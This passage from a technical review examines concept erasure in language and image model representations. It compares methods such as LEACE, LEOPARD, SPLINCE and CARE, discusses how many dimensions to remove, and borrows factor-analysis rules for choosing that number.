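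Conceptors also depend on the coordinates. The term α⁻²I treats all directions equally, so stretching the coordinates changes how much the conceptor removes. Picozzi uses the same kind of soft count to measure how many directions affect a model's output. Edits based on the output metric differed substantially between coordinate systems when he added the identity matrix, but stayed consistent when he replaced it with a matrix that changed along with the coordinates.

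There is some evidence that soft removal can separate related concepts. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues combined a conceptor for abortion with I − C for LGBTQ rights. They then gave a small language model questions with four answers: one only about abortion, one only about LGBTQ rights, one about both and one about neither. The average probability of the abortion answer rose from 0.20 to 0.27, while that of the LGBTQ rights answer fell from 0.31 to 0.22. The team took these figures from the best settings it found and did not compare the method with a hard projection.

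Soft removal with a conceptor is much less suitable for hiding a concept from new probes than for changing a model's behaviour. With any finite aperture, I − C leaves some of the activation along every direction, and a new probe can scale it back up. A fixed later layer can't make that adjustment.

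## Does the lesson of factor analysis hold when the subspace is thrown away?

In most simulations of factor analysis, a missing factor does more harm than an extra one. Applied to concept erasure, this would mean removing a few extra dimensions when the right number is uncertain. That advice appears to hold only under special conditions, because factor analysts keep the subspace they estimate and concept erasure deletes it. No published study seems to have tested the advice for erasure, so this section reasons mostly from findings that researchers collected for other purposes.

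### Keeping a surplus dimension and removing one

Extracting an extra factor leaves the real ones inside the estimated subspace. *Huber Principal Component Analysis for Large-dimensional Factor Models* (2023) shows that, as the data grow, estimates of the real factors converge on the truth even if the analyst extracts too many factors, but not if the analyst extracts too few. This agrees with what Fava found in simulations with strong loadings.

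After erasure, people use what lies outside the estimated subspace, so each extra dimension removed leaves less to use. Removing a direction that holds only noise loses nothing of value, but if the direction encodes people's professions, nobody can recover that information from the edited representations.

The damage from removing an extra dimension therefore depends on how the method selected it. In a 768-dimensional space, a random direction accounts on average for 1/768, or 0.13%, of the squared length of any given vector. This helps explain why removing random dimensions barely affected the language model in the LEACE experiments. But erasure methods select directions that help predict the concept, and Kumar and colleagues showed that these can also carry information about other attributes.

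Splitting one factor into several is one of the main problems with extracting too many factors. It does no harm by itself in erasure, because a projection depends only on the subspace it removes. Any damage comes from removing the extra dimension.

Removing too few dimensions leaves part of the concept readable, but it doesn't distort the remaining information. In factor analysis, keeping too few factors can distort the ones that are kept, for example by merging worry and sociability into one factor.

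| Error or choice | Factors kept | Dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|
| One too few | A real factor is missing, and others may fuse | Part of the concept stays readable |
| One too many | A noise factor appears, or a real factor splits | All information along the extra direction disappears |
| Turning the axes | Changes how people interpret the factors | Changes nothing |
| Correcting an excess | Refit with fewer factors | Go back to the original representations, if they still exist |

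### Factors come from correlations, concept directions from labels

Factor analysis finds directions that explain why variables vary together, without using labels. So the strongest direction may be unrelated to the concept someone wants to erase.

*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* compared principal components with the directions that separate text sources, the unwanted attribute, in embeddings of US Supreme Court documents. With two sources, the leading principal component captured 98% of the subspace that separated them in one embedding model but only 5% in another. With three sources, removing the leading component from the second model's embeddings did not change a linear classifier's score of 0.986, while an eraser fitted to the source labels lowered it to 0.611.

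Removing more dimensions doesn't necessarily fix a poor choice of directions. In the same study's trilingual collection, the researchers took 32 directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks embeddings into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Projecting out these directions left the language almost perfectly readable, with a score of 0.998. Multiplying them by the covariance matrix and projecting out the result lowered the score to 0.616. The second edit works better because it removes everything that covaries with the 32 features, including the correlated traces that the first edit leaves in other directions.

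The share of variance explained, a familiar guide in factor analysis, can also mislead. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) ran a component analysis on the differences between word pairs such as "he" and "she". The first component explained about 48% of the variance, and ten components were needed to exceed 93%. But removing only the first brought "direct bias", the average projection of gender-neutral words onto the gender direction, close to zero.

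This measure overstates how well the one-dimensional edit works, because it covers little more than the direction the edit deletes. A broader test of associations between words gave erratic results as Kresin and colleagues removed more components, so some bias probably lay outside the deleted direction. Still, someone who removed ten components to account for 93% of the variance would have had little evidence that the last nine were mainly about gender.

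### An example with three classes

Suppose a representation has three coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation one. The concept has three equally common classes, and their means on the first two coordinates are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The third coordinate holds an unrelated property with two equally common values, whose means are +1 and −1. The three class means don't lie on a line, so hiding the class from linear probes requires removing two dimensions, as the K − 1 rule allows.

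The table shows the accuracy of the best possible classifier after each edit.

| Coordinates removed | Accuracy on class | Accuracy on property |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| First | 58.9% | 84.1% |
| First and second | 33.3% | 84.1% |
| All three | 33.3% | 50.0% |

After the first coordinate is removed, the class means on the second are 0, 1 and −1. The best classifier puts its boundaries halfway between them, at 0.5 and −0.5. It is right about 69.1% of the time for each outer class and 38.3% for the middle one, for an average of 58.9%. Guessing would give 33.3%, so removing only the first coordinate leaves a lot of information about the class.

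Removing the second coordinate eliminates this leakage. Removing the third has no further benefit and reduces prediction of the other property to chance. A factor analyst who kept the third coordinate by mistake would have an extra factor to interpret, but would still have all the information about the class.

The example favors erasure because the concept and the property occupy separate coordinates. If the property is instead tilted by 45 degrees, it lies equally along the second and third coordinates, with means of ±0.71 on each. Someone who knows the class can subtract its mean, add the two coordinates and still identify the property 84.1% of the time. After the edit removes the second coordinate, only the third is left, and accuracy falls to 76.0%. This person knows the class throughout, so none of the fall comes from losing information about the class.

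In this version, removing the second dimension causes damage even though that dimension isn't surplus. No linear edit can avoid this, because making the three class means coincide requires removing all variation along the first two coordinates. The result can depend only on the third.

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) describes the same conflict in models that process images and text. Its method adds a neutral baseline back along the deleted directions. This recentres the embeddings, which may help later layers handle them, but a shared baseline can't restore differences between individual inputs.

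### When extra dimensions are safe to remove

Economists have studied a case in which people do delete factors, and there the advice to err on the high side holds up well. Moon and Weidner (2015), in *Linear Regression for Panel with Unknown Number of Factors*, consider data on many units, such as US states, over many periods. The aim is to estimate the effect β of some variable X on an outcome Y:

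Y = βX + factors + noise

The factors are unobserved influences that affect all the units to different degrees. If they correlate with X, they bias the estimate of β, so the analyst projects them out, but doesn't know how many there are.

Moon and Weidner simulated data with two factors and a true effect of 1. With 100 units and 100 periods, the average error in the estimated effect was 0.231 when they removed no factors, 0.119 when they removed one, and −0.005 when they removed two, three, four or five. The spread of the estimates barely changed when they removed more than two. They prove that, under certain conditions, removing surplus factors does not change the estimate's distribution in very large samples.

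One of those conditions is that X still varies substantially after the factors are removed. This rules out what Moon and Weidner call "low-rank regressors", variables whose variation fits into a few dimensions. In their simulation, part of X varied independently for every unit and period, so losing three extra dimensions out of 100 did very little harm. By contrast, the property in the three-class example occupies only one dimension, and removing a single badly chosen dimension destroys it. If the information worth keeping in a network is similarly concentrated, the economists' result does not show that removing extra dimensions is harmless.

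Their method also estimates the factors from what remains of Y after subtracting the estimated effect of X, so the extra factors mostly fit noise. Concept erasure has no equivalent step to protect all the other concepts in a representation.

Even in this favourable case, removing surplus factors does some harm when the data are limited. With 100 units but only ten periods, a test that should wrongly reject the true effect 5% of the time did so 25% of the time with two factors removed and 35% with five. Moon and Weidner therefore recommend overestimating the number of factors only "within a reasonable range".

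They also suggest reporting results for a range of factor counts to show whether the exact choice matters, a check that would suit erasure well. In real data on divorce-law reform in 48 states, ten criteria for choosing the number of factors gave answers from one to nine, but the estimated effects of the reform changed little once they had removed about two factors.

### What survives the comparison

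One part of the psychometric lesson carries over directly. Missing a dimension leaves real structure behind, as the 58.9% accuracy in the three-class example shows, and more data doesn't remove that structure.

Analysts also estimate weak directions poorly from small samples. Jin and colleagues measured how this affects erasure by generating representations with 1,024 independent coordinates, where the label depended only on the sign of the first. Deleting that coordinate would hide the label completely. They instead estimated the direction from the difference between the class means in a sample, removed it, and trained a new linear probe on separate data.

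| Examples used to estimate the direction | Probe's score after removal (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |
| True direction known | 0.499 |

The concept has only one dimension, although the high scores look like evidence of another. The scores are high because small random differences between the class means add up over the other 1,023 coordinates and tilt the estimated direction away from the true one. A rough calculation puts this error at about 76 degrees with 100 examples and about 24 degrees with 8,000.

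Removing more dimensions would be a poor remedy here, and using more examples would help far more. After the first edit, the class means of the 100 examples already coincide, so the same method can't estimate a second direction from them. Removing a random direction would delete only about 0.1% of the concept's squared length.

Small samples can also make the estimated number of dimensions too large. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) sized a concept subspace by keeping enough directions to explain 98% of the variance. With limited data, this rule seemed to retain noisy directions that disappeared when more data were available. An analyst with a small sample could therefore remove too many dimensions and still miss much of the concept.

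### When to remove one more dimension

Neither "remove more when in doubt" nor its opposite works as a general rule, but the trade-off can be written down. Let L(k) be the leakage after removing k dimensions and D(k) the collateral damage. Let a and b be the weights that someone gives to one percentage point of each. The total cost is

C(k) = aL(k) + bD(k)

Removing one more dimension is worthwhile only if it lowers this cost, so that C(k + 1) < C(k). Rearranging gives

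a[L(k) − L(k + 1)] > b[D(k + 1) − D(k)]

In words, the weighted fall in leakage must exceed the weighted rise in damage. If several other properties matter, D can be a weighted sum of the damage to each. This sum will still omit any property that nobody measured, which is a reason to give damage more weight when others will reuse the representations for new tasks.

In the tilted example, removing the first coordinate does no damage to the property, so it is worthwhile for anyone who cares about leakage. The best linear probe then identifies the class about 55.5% of the time, slightly below the earlier 58.9%, because the property now acts as noise on the second coordinate. Removing the second coordinate lowers leakage by about 22.2 points, to 33.3%, and damages the property by 8.1 points. This is worthwhile unless a point of damage counts for more than about 2.7 times as much as a point of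 leakage. Removing the third would damage the property by another 26 points without lowering leakage, so no positive weights could justify it.

Applying the rule one step at a time can end the removal too early, because the first step may barely reduce leakage even when several steps together would reduce it substantially, as with INLP on the biographies. It is safer to calculate C(k) over a range of k and choose the k that gives the lowest value, provided the method finds good directions at each k.

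For privacy, leakage usually deserves a much larger weight than damage. Suppose a company wants to share its embeddings without revealing the class, and counts a point of leakage as five times as bad as a point of damage. In the tilted example, the second removal reduces weighted leakage by 5 × 22.2 = 111 and adds 8.1 points of damage, so the company should make it. But it should keep the third dimension, which contains nothing more about the class.

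A company may also have a fixed limit on leakage, perhaps set by a regulator. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* suggests either choosing a threshold for erasure and making the smallest edit that meets it, or plotting erasure and usefulness together and looking for a plateau. With a fixed threshold, damage to the embeddings doesn't affect how many dimensions are removed, so the company should check separately whether the embeddings are still worth sharing.

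Causal tests need different weights, because damage to anything other than the concept can produce a false positive. In the tilted example, a later layer could identify the property by adding the second and third coordinates, without using the class. Its accuracy would be about 80.4%. Removing both class dimensions would lower that to 76.0%, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer had been using the class.

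If the researcher counts damage four times as heavily as leakage, the second removal adds 4 × 8.1 = 32.4 in weighted damage but reduces leakage by only 22.2, so the edit should stop at one dimension. A change in the layer's accuracy would then be easier to interpret, but finding no change would prove little, because much of the class information would still be there. Measuring the property directly after the edit is a better check for damage than removing an equal number of random directions as a control. In a large network, random directions would probably miss the property, so the control would look harmless even when the real edit had damaged the property.

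Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, that information left after an edit matters in a causal test only if the existing network already uses it. When the goal is to protect an attribute, the remaining information matters even if someone would have to train a new model to use it. Canby and colleagues therefore judged edits with probes that had never been trained on edited representations.

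They tested BERT on choosing between singular and plural verbs. "Completeness" measured how thoroughly an edit changed the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, and "selectivity" measured how little it changed the same information about another nearby noun. They combined completeness C and selectivity S into a single score for reliability, their harmonic mean:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

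In BERT's final layer, INLP scored best with 8 dimensions removed and RLACE with 33, so the best number depended on the method even on one task. INLP's completeness was 0.33 and its selectivity 0.78, which gives a reliability of 0.46.

The harmonic mean implicitly weights completeness (C) and selectivity (S), and the weights change with the scores. For small changes, a gain in completeness is worth (S/C)² times as much as an equal gain in selectivity. At INLP's best setting this ratio is about 5.5, so the score strongly favours more thorough erasure. A researcher whose main worry is a false positive might reasonably want to favour selectivity instead, and should choose the weights explicitly.

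Changing a concept's value may also work better than removing it. Canby and colleagues tried a method that used the same kind of classifiers as INLP but pushed each representation towards the opposite value, such as plural instead of singular. It reached a reliability of 0.83. Part of its advantage over removal may come from the probes, which were trained on singular and plural subjects but never on subjects with no number.

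## How much other information is lost as more dimensions are removed

Applying the decision rule to a real network requires measuring leakage and collateral damage for many different numbers of removed dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger did this on three datasets with LEOPARD, which learns a projection of any rank the user chooses.

### How LEOPARD chooses a subspace

LEOPARD tries to match the classes' whole distributions, and not only their means as LEACE does. It compares two classes by looking at pairs of edited representations:

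MMD² = average similarity within class 1 + average similarity within class 2 − 2 × average similarity across the classes

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions using the similarity between points. The similarity of two points x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is one for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart. With unlimited data, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

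In the earlier example with doctors and lawyers, half the men were at 3 and half at −3, while half the women were at 1 and half at −1. With σ = 2, the average similarity is 0.51 between two men, 0.80 between two women, and 0.37 between a man and a woman. MMD² is therefore 0.51 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.57, even though both groups have a mean of zero.

Training adjusts the projection to minimize this number at the chosen rank. But minimizing it does not directly force the means together, so strong linear traces of the concept can survive. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore also tested a "cascaded" version, which first removes K − 1 dimensions with an orthogonal form of LEACE and then trains LEOPARD on the rest.

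### Removing most of BERT's dimensions

The table shows results for BERT's representations of biographies. The probes for both gender and profession were neural networks. For the cascaded version, the number of dimensions removed includes the one that LEACE removes.

| Dimensions removed, of 768 | Gender, standard | Profession, standard | Gender, cascaded | Profession, cascaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
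| 0 | 99.4% | 80.0% | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 18 | 98.4% | 79.6% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 268 | 93.4% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 518 | 88.2% | 77.4% | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 618 | 82.1% | 75.5% | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 718 | 69.0% | 67.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% | 53.5% | 33.5% |

In the cascaded version, removing the first 268 dimensions lowered profession accuracy by 4.5 points, or about 1.7 points per hundred dimensions. Going from 518 to 618 lowered it by 4.6 points, and going from 618 to 718 lowered it by 11.4. Meanwhile, the benefit shrank, with those last two steps lowering gender accuracy by only 3.8 and 1.8 points. Under the decision rule, going from 618 to 718 is worthwhile only if a point of leakage counts more than six times as much as a point of damage.

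Saillenfest and Lemberger's two ways of choosing a rank, by threshold or by plateau, can give different answers. If a company accepts gender accuracy of up to 60%, the smallest tested cascaded edit that meets this threshold removes 518 dimensions and leaves profession accuracy at 70.1%. Someone looking for a plateau would probably remove about 618 dimensions, where gender accuracy levels off.

The number of dimensions that must be removed to meet the threshold also depends on the version of the method, so the rank has to be chosen separately for each. Standard LEOPARD has to remove 758 dimensions to get below 60%, and profession accuracy then falls to 53.4%.

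Fairness improved as leakage fell, but not in proportion. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained new profession classifiers on the edited biographies and measured the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifiers recognised their profession. Removing 418 dimensions with the cascaded version reduced this gap from 0.156 to 0.104, and reduced the correlation between the gap in each profession and its share of women from 0.84 to 0.27. Removing another hundred dimensions left the gap almost unchanged at 0.106 but reduced the correlation to 0.13.

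### Word embeddings and tweets

The second dataset contained 300-dimensional word embeddings, with words labelled masculine, feminine or neutral. There was no second label to predict, so Saillenfest and Lemberger measured damage in two other ways. One was neighbour overlap: of the half of the vocabulary closest to a word before the edit, how much was still in the closest half afterwards? The other was how well similarities between embeddings matched human judgements for 196 pairs of words. These are the cascaded results:

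| Dimensions removed, of 300 | Gender accuracy | Neighbour overlap | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 68.1% | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 45.4% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 35.4% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 275 | 34.2% | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 0.50 | – |

Increasing the number of removed dimensions from 100 to 200 did no further harm as measured by human judgements, but did some harm as measured by neighbour overlap. A researcher who used only the human judgements would conclude that erasure improved without further harm. The slight rise in score after 25 dimensions is not necessarily an improvement, since removing random directions also raised this kind of score in experiments by Haghighatkhah and colleagues.

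In the third dataset, which was made up of tweets, the concept to erase was dialect (African-American or Standard American English) and the information to preserve was sentiment (happy or sad). The cascaded version removed 285 of 300 dimensions. Dialect accuracy fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 70.2%. On the biographies, removing a similar share of the dimensions had lowered profession accuracy by 26 points.

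The difference probably depends largely on what information had to be kept. Sentiment has two labels here, so a single direction can represent it, and the network that produced these embeddings had been fine-tuned to predict it. Separating 28 professions takes many more directions. The tweet dataset also balances dialect and sentiment, whereas gender and profession are correlated in the biographies.

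Even so, two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, worked better than the projection on the tweets, reducing dialect accuracy to 53.7% and leaving sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that a projection may have to remove a large subspace when a network encodes the concept nonlinearly.

### Why damage isn't proportional to removed rank

In the biographies table, profession accuracy is 75.5% both when cascaded LEOPARD removes 268 dimensions and when the standard version removes 618. Removing the extra 350 dimensions didn't lower profession accuracy further, but it didn't hide gender better either. Gender was slightly easier to predict after the standard version (82.1%) than after the cascaded one (79.7%).

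Representations can also lose a lot of information while losing few dimensions. After FaRM edited the biography representations, they still spanned 759 of the 768 dimensions, but profession accuracy had fallen to 55.6%. A nonlinear edit can scramble information without removing many dimensions, so the number of dimensions lost would reflect very little of this damage.

For projections, redundancy explains much of the pattern. Suppose 16 coordinates each carry a weak copy of the same binary property, with means of 0.5 and −0.5 for its two values and independent noise of standard deviation one. The best classifier averages the copies and is right 97.7% of the time. Deleting four coordinates lowers accuracy to 95.8%, deleting eight lowers it to 92.1%, and deleting 12 lowers it to 84.1%. Deleting the last four causes by far the largest drop, to 50%. The biographies show the same pattern, with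 a slow decline at first and a steep one at the end.

But removing one well-chosen dimension can lower accuracy as much as removing all 16. The two class means differ along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so projecting it out makes the two distributions identical and accuracy falls to 50%. Redundancy therefore protects a property against edits that miss this direction, but not against erasing a concept that happens to lie along it.

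Experiments by Avitan and colleagues show that erasing a concept does more damage to attributes that are correlated with it. Every MANCE++ edit begins by removing three dimensions. Damage stayed within one point for only 19 of the 40 facial attributes when the attributes to preserve were those most correlated with the erased one, compared with 39 when they were the five least correlated.

When the nonlinear stage that follows was not restricted to directions in which natural representations vary, damage stayed within one point in only 20 of the 39 language-model settings, compared with 33 when it was restricted. Neither the removed rank nor the average step size, which was the same in both versions, can explain that difference.

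### Comparing an edit with random directions

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues compared each targeted edit with removing the same number of random directions. If the random edit did as much harm, they found no evidence that the network used the property.

Their full results also show what random removal costs at different ranks. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any edit.

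| Property erased | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, targeted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Beginnings of phrases | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |

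Removing a third of the space at random lowered word-prediction accuracy by less than five points, and removing three quarters lowered it by 38, as we would again expect from redundancy. In the last row, the random edit had already destroyed most of BERT's ability to predict words, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical relations.

Elazar and colleagues' counts of removed directions can exceed the number of dimensions actually removed. When they repeated the experiment with the predicted words hidden from BERT, they listed 820 directions for grammatical relations, more than the space has dimensions, so some of the directions must have overlapped.

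A second control tests more directly whether an edit removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the network as extra inputs and retrained its final layer, which should restore accuracy if the edit removed only the property. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

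*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three removal methods using both controls. In two of the three cases tested, random projections hurt the main task more than INLP did, so those results give no evidence that the network uses the erased property. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, and the network also recovered better after these methods when it was given the erased labels.

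However, an edit that removes only a few dimensions passes the comparison with a random control more easily. In the example with 16 coordinates, removing one typical random direction lowers accuracy only from 97.7% to about 97.4%, so almost any harmful edit would lower it more.

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found that the test can also miss a property that the network should need. They tested classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another, on examples whose answers depend on exactly two features. These are the relation between two swapped words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and whether the context reverses the inference. For example, "she ate an apple" implies that she ate fruit, but "she ate no fruit" implies that she ate no apples.

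INLP cut one model's probe accuracy from about 81% to 40% for the word relation and from 88% to 41% for the context. Removing either feature or both changed the model's task accuracy by at most 0.4 points from its original 79.8%. By the logic of amnesic probing, the model uses neither feature, even though these features determine the answer.

Rozanova and colleagues then erased the answer. New linear probes could predict it only 41% of the time, but the model's accuracy fell by just 1.6 points. In another model, accuracy fell by 16.5 points. They suspect that the representations are highly redundant and that INLP removed too little. The model's classifier may also use traces that linear probes miss, since the usual classifier in these models has a hidden layer. A purely linear classifier could hardly stay at 78% accuracy when new linear probes score 41%.

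Their random controls were also erratic. When all but three dimensions were removed at random, the model was sometimes as accurate as before and sometimes far less accurate. A single random draw can therefore make a property look important or irrelevant by luck. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a 2026 study of steering, found that adding one random direction to a language model's representations lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The probe's direction had much larger effects, but the random direction was clearly not neutral. Many random draws would be better than one, and would show how much the control varies.

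Rozanova and colleagues suggest also running the test in reverse, by removing everything except the directions that INLP found. They call this mnestic probing. As they restored more of the directions for the answer or the word relation, the model's accuracy rose faster and more steadily than with random directions. For the context feature, accuracy did not rise dramatically faster than with random directions, so the evidence that the model uses that feature remains weak.

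### Protecting information by name

All these tests measure damage after the edit. If someone knows beforehand what has to survive, the edit can take it into account. SPLICE, which Holstege and colleagues renamed SPLINCE in the published version, puts two conditions on the projection P:

PΣₓz = 0 and PΣₓy = Σₓy

SPLINCE uses a projection that makes the representations' cross-covariance with the concept (Σₓz) zero and leaves their cross-covariance with the protected task (Σₓy) unchanged. Among the projections that meet both conditions, it picks the one that changes the representations least on average.

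CARE, a method for image generators by Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, protects concepts differently. In its simplest form, it first strips the retained directions out of the target direction t:

t⊥ = (I − RRᵀ)t

The columns of R span the directions to keep. CARE then removes only t⊥ from a vector v:

v′ = v − t⊥(t⊥ᵀv) / (t⊥ᵀt⊥)

Any vector in the retained subspace is perpendicular to t⊥, so the edit leaves it unchanged. But applying the edit to the target t gives t − t⊥ = RRᵀt, so the part of t that lies in the retained subspace remains.

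A small example shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. The concept lies along t = (0.6, 0.8), and the task we want to protect lies along (1, 0). Each edit in the table removes one dimension.

| Edit | Point (x₁, x₂) becomes | What is left of the concept direction | What is left of the task direction |
|---|---|---|---|
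| Remove t at a right angle | (0.64x₁ − 0.48x₂, −0.48x₁ + 0.36x₂) | Nothing | (0.64, −0.48), 80% of its length |
| SPLINCE | (x₁ − 0.75x₂, 0) | Nothing | (1, 0), unchanged |
| CARE's projection | (x₁, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (1, 0), unchanged |

SPLINCE keeps the task signal at full size, but it mixes 0.75x₂ into the coordinate that carries the task, which raises the standard deviation around the signal from 1 to 1.25. The ratio of signal to standard deviation is 0.8, the same as after the ordinary projection, so a retrained linear model gains nothing from SPLINCE unless it penalises large weights. CARE adds no such noise, but a new probe can still detect the concept from the 0.6 that remains.

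Both problems get worse as the two directions overlap more. If the concept lies along (0.96, 0.28), SPLINCE has to subtract about 3.4x₂, and CARE leaves 0.96 of the concept direction. If the two directions coincide, SPLINCE's conditions contradict each other, and CARE removes nothing because t⊥ is zero.

SPLINCE can still help when the later layers stay fixed. Holstege and colleagues tested it on how language models choose between "he" and "she" after a profession is mentioned. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, while preserving facts, such as waitresses being women. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this multiplier to 0.85 and SPLINCE to 0.79, where 1 means no effect. For the factual score, the multiplier was 15.71 originally, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE.

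SPLINCE strengthened the model's use of factual gender here, as it also did in Llama 2 13B, but in Llama 3 8B the multiplier fell from 19.02 to 13.43. Preserving a covariance evidently doesn't keep a model's behaviour the same. Holstege and colleagues also report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, because it prioritizes preserving the task's covariance over making a small change.

CARE works on the vectors through which the words of a prompt influence an image. The version that Upman and colleagues tested uses the direction d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t, where the rows of B represent M retained concepts. With a large γ, d points along the raw target direction t, and with a γ close to zero, it points along t⊥.

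One experiment compared CARE with an older method by erasing the actor Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion and scoring how well the resulting images matched his name. The score was 30.8 before erasure, 20.7 after the older method removed the raw direction, and 18.4 after CARE. CARE also changed images of other people less. For Tom Cruise, a standard measure of change between sets of images was 13.1 with the older method and 5.9 with CARE.

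Too much protection made the erasure fail. In a smaller run, γ = 0.2 gave a score of 17.2, but γ = 0.1 gave 30.0, close to the score of an unedited model. Retaining concepts too similar to Bruce Lee also weakened the erasure, raising the score from 17.2 to 22.9, as expected from the overlap in the formula. Unexpectedly, images of Tom Cruise also changed more with those concepts.

These scores measure the images the model produces. Upman and colleagues did not train new probes on the edited vectors, so the results don't measure how much information about Bruce Lee remained in those vectors.

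## Can a statistical rule choose the number?

Measuring leakage and damage at dozens of ranks takes a lot of work, so a rule that picks the number directly from the data would be useful. Psychometricians have proposed many such rules for factor analysis and tested them on simulated data. The better rules check whether a factor is stronger than noise alone would produce. A similar check could work for concept erasure, but it would only partly determine how many dimensions to remove.

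### Comparing eigenvalues with noise

A popular rule is to keep every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds one, because such a factor accounts for more variance than a single standardised item, which has a variance of one. Preacher and MacCallum trace the rule to Louis Guttman, who showed in 1954 that if the factor model holds exactly in a whole population, there are at least as many factors as eigenvalues above one. They accept this result but object to using it on samples.

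In a sample, even completely unrelated items produce eigenvalues above one. Dobriban and Owen (2019), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, give the formula for the largest eigenvalue that noise produces when p unrelated items have n respondents:

(1 + √(p/n))²

With 200 respondents and 20 items, the predicted largest eigenvalue is about 1.73. The same theory predicts that about nine of the 20 eigenvalues will exceed one, so the rule would give about nine factors for data that have none. Increasing the sample to 2,000 respondents lowers the largest eigenvalue to 1.21, but nearly half of the eigenvalues still exceed one because their average is always one.

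Raymond Cattell proposed another method, the scree plot, in 1966. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looks for the point where they stop dropping sharply. Choosing that point takes judgement, as the eigenvalues from a 69-item questionnaire show. *Psychometric evaluation of a psychosocial wellbeing questionnaire for older adults in Sibu* (2026) gives the first ten, along with the average eigenvalues from 100 random datasets of the same size.

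| Factor | Observed eigenvalue | Average from random data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.07 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 6.87 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 4.65 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 2.70 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 1.51 | 1.35 |
| 9 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 1.31 |

Someone looking for the sharpest drop would keep one factor, but there are smaller drops after the third and the sixth. The eigenvalues-above-one rule would keep at least ten.

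Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, compares the two columns. It accepts factors one at a time and stops at the first whose eigenvalue doesn't exceed its random counterpart. Here it keeps nine factors, but the ninth eigenvalue exceeds its counterpart by only 0.01. Many analysts now use the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues instead of their average, and the ninth factor would probably fail that stricter test. The random data can come from a random number generator or from shuffling each item's answers among the respondents, which destroys the correlations but keeps the answers realistic.

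Researchers don't always follow a statistical rule's result. *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5* (2026) evaluated a 25-item personality questionnaire in Arabic. The fifth eigenvalue was 1.09, which passed the eigenvalues-above-one rule but fell below parallel analysis's threshold of 1.33. The researchers extracted five factors anyway because the questionnaire's theory specified five.

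Parallel analysis can also be too strict after a very strong factor. In the wellbeing questionnaire, the first eigenvalue is 24.07 out of a total of 69, so the other 68 average only 0.66. In the random data, the corresponding 68 average 0.99. The later factors are therefore compared with a threshold meant for data in which no earlier factor has taken up any of the variance. Dobriban and Owen call this problem shadowing. To correct it, they estimate the strong factor's contribution, subtract it from the data, and test what remains against a new threshold.

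### Testing whether the accepted factors are enough

Sequential eigenvalue tests avoid shadowing by including the accepted factors in the simulated data. *Testing the number of required dimensions in exploratory factor analysis* (Achim, 2017) describes a family of these tests called NEST. To test whether two factors are enough, the analyst fits a two-factor model and generates 500 datasets from it. If at most 25 of them have a third eigenvalue as large as that of the real data, the analyst concludes that two factors are too few and tests three.

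The comparison data method also simulates datasets from models with more and more factors, but it compares all the simulated eigenvalues with those of the real data. It stops when adding another factor no longer significantly improves the match.

Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial method (MAP) chooses the number of components without simulated data. It removes components from the items one at a time and, after each removal, averages the squares of the correlations that remain, called partial correlations. It then keeps the number of components that gives the lowest average. Removing too many raises the average again, because the later components take out variance that belongs to individual items.

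Suppose three worry items load 0.9 on one factor and three sociability items load on another, uncorrelated factor. The table shows the average squared partial correlation with unlimited data.

| Components removed | Sociability loadings of 0.8 | Sociability loadings of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.213 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.132 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

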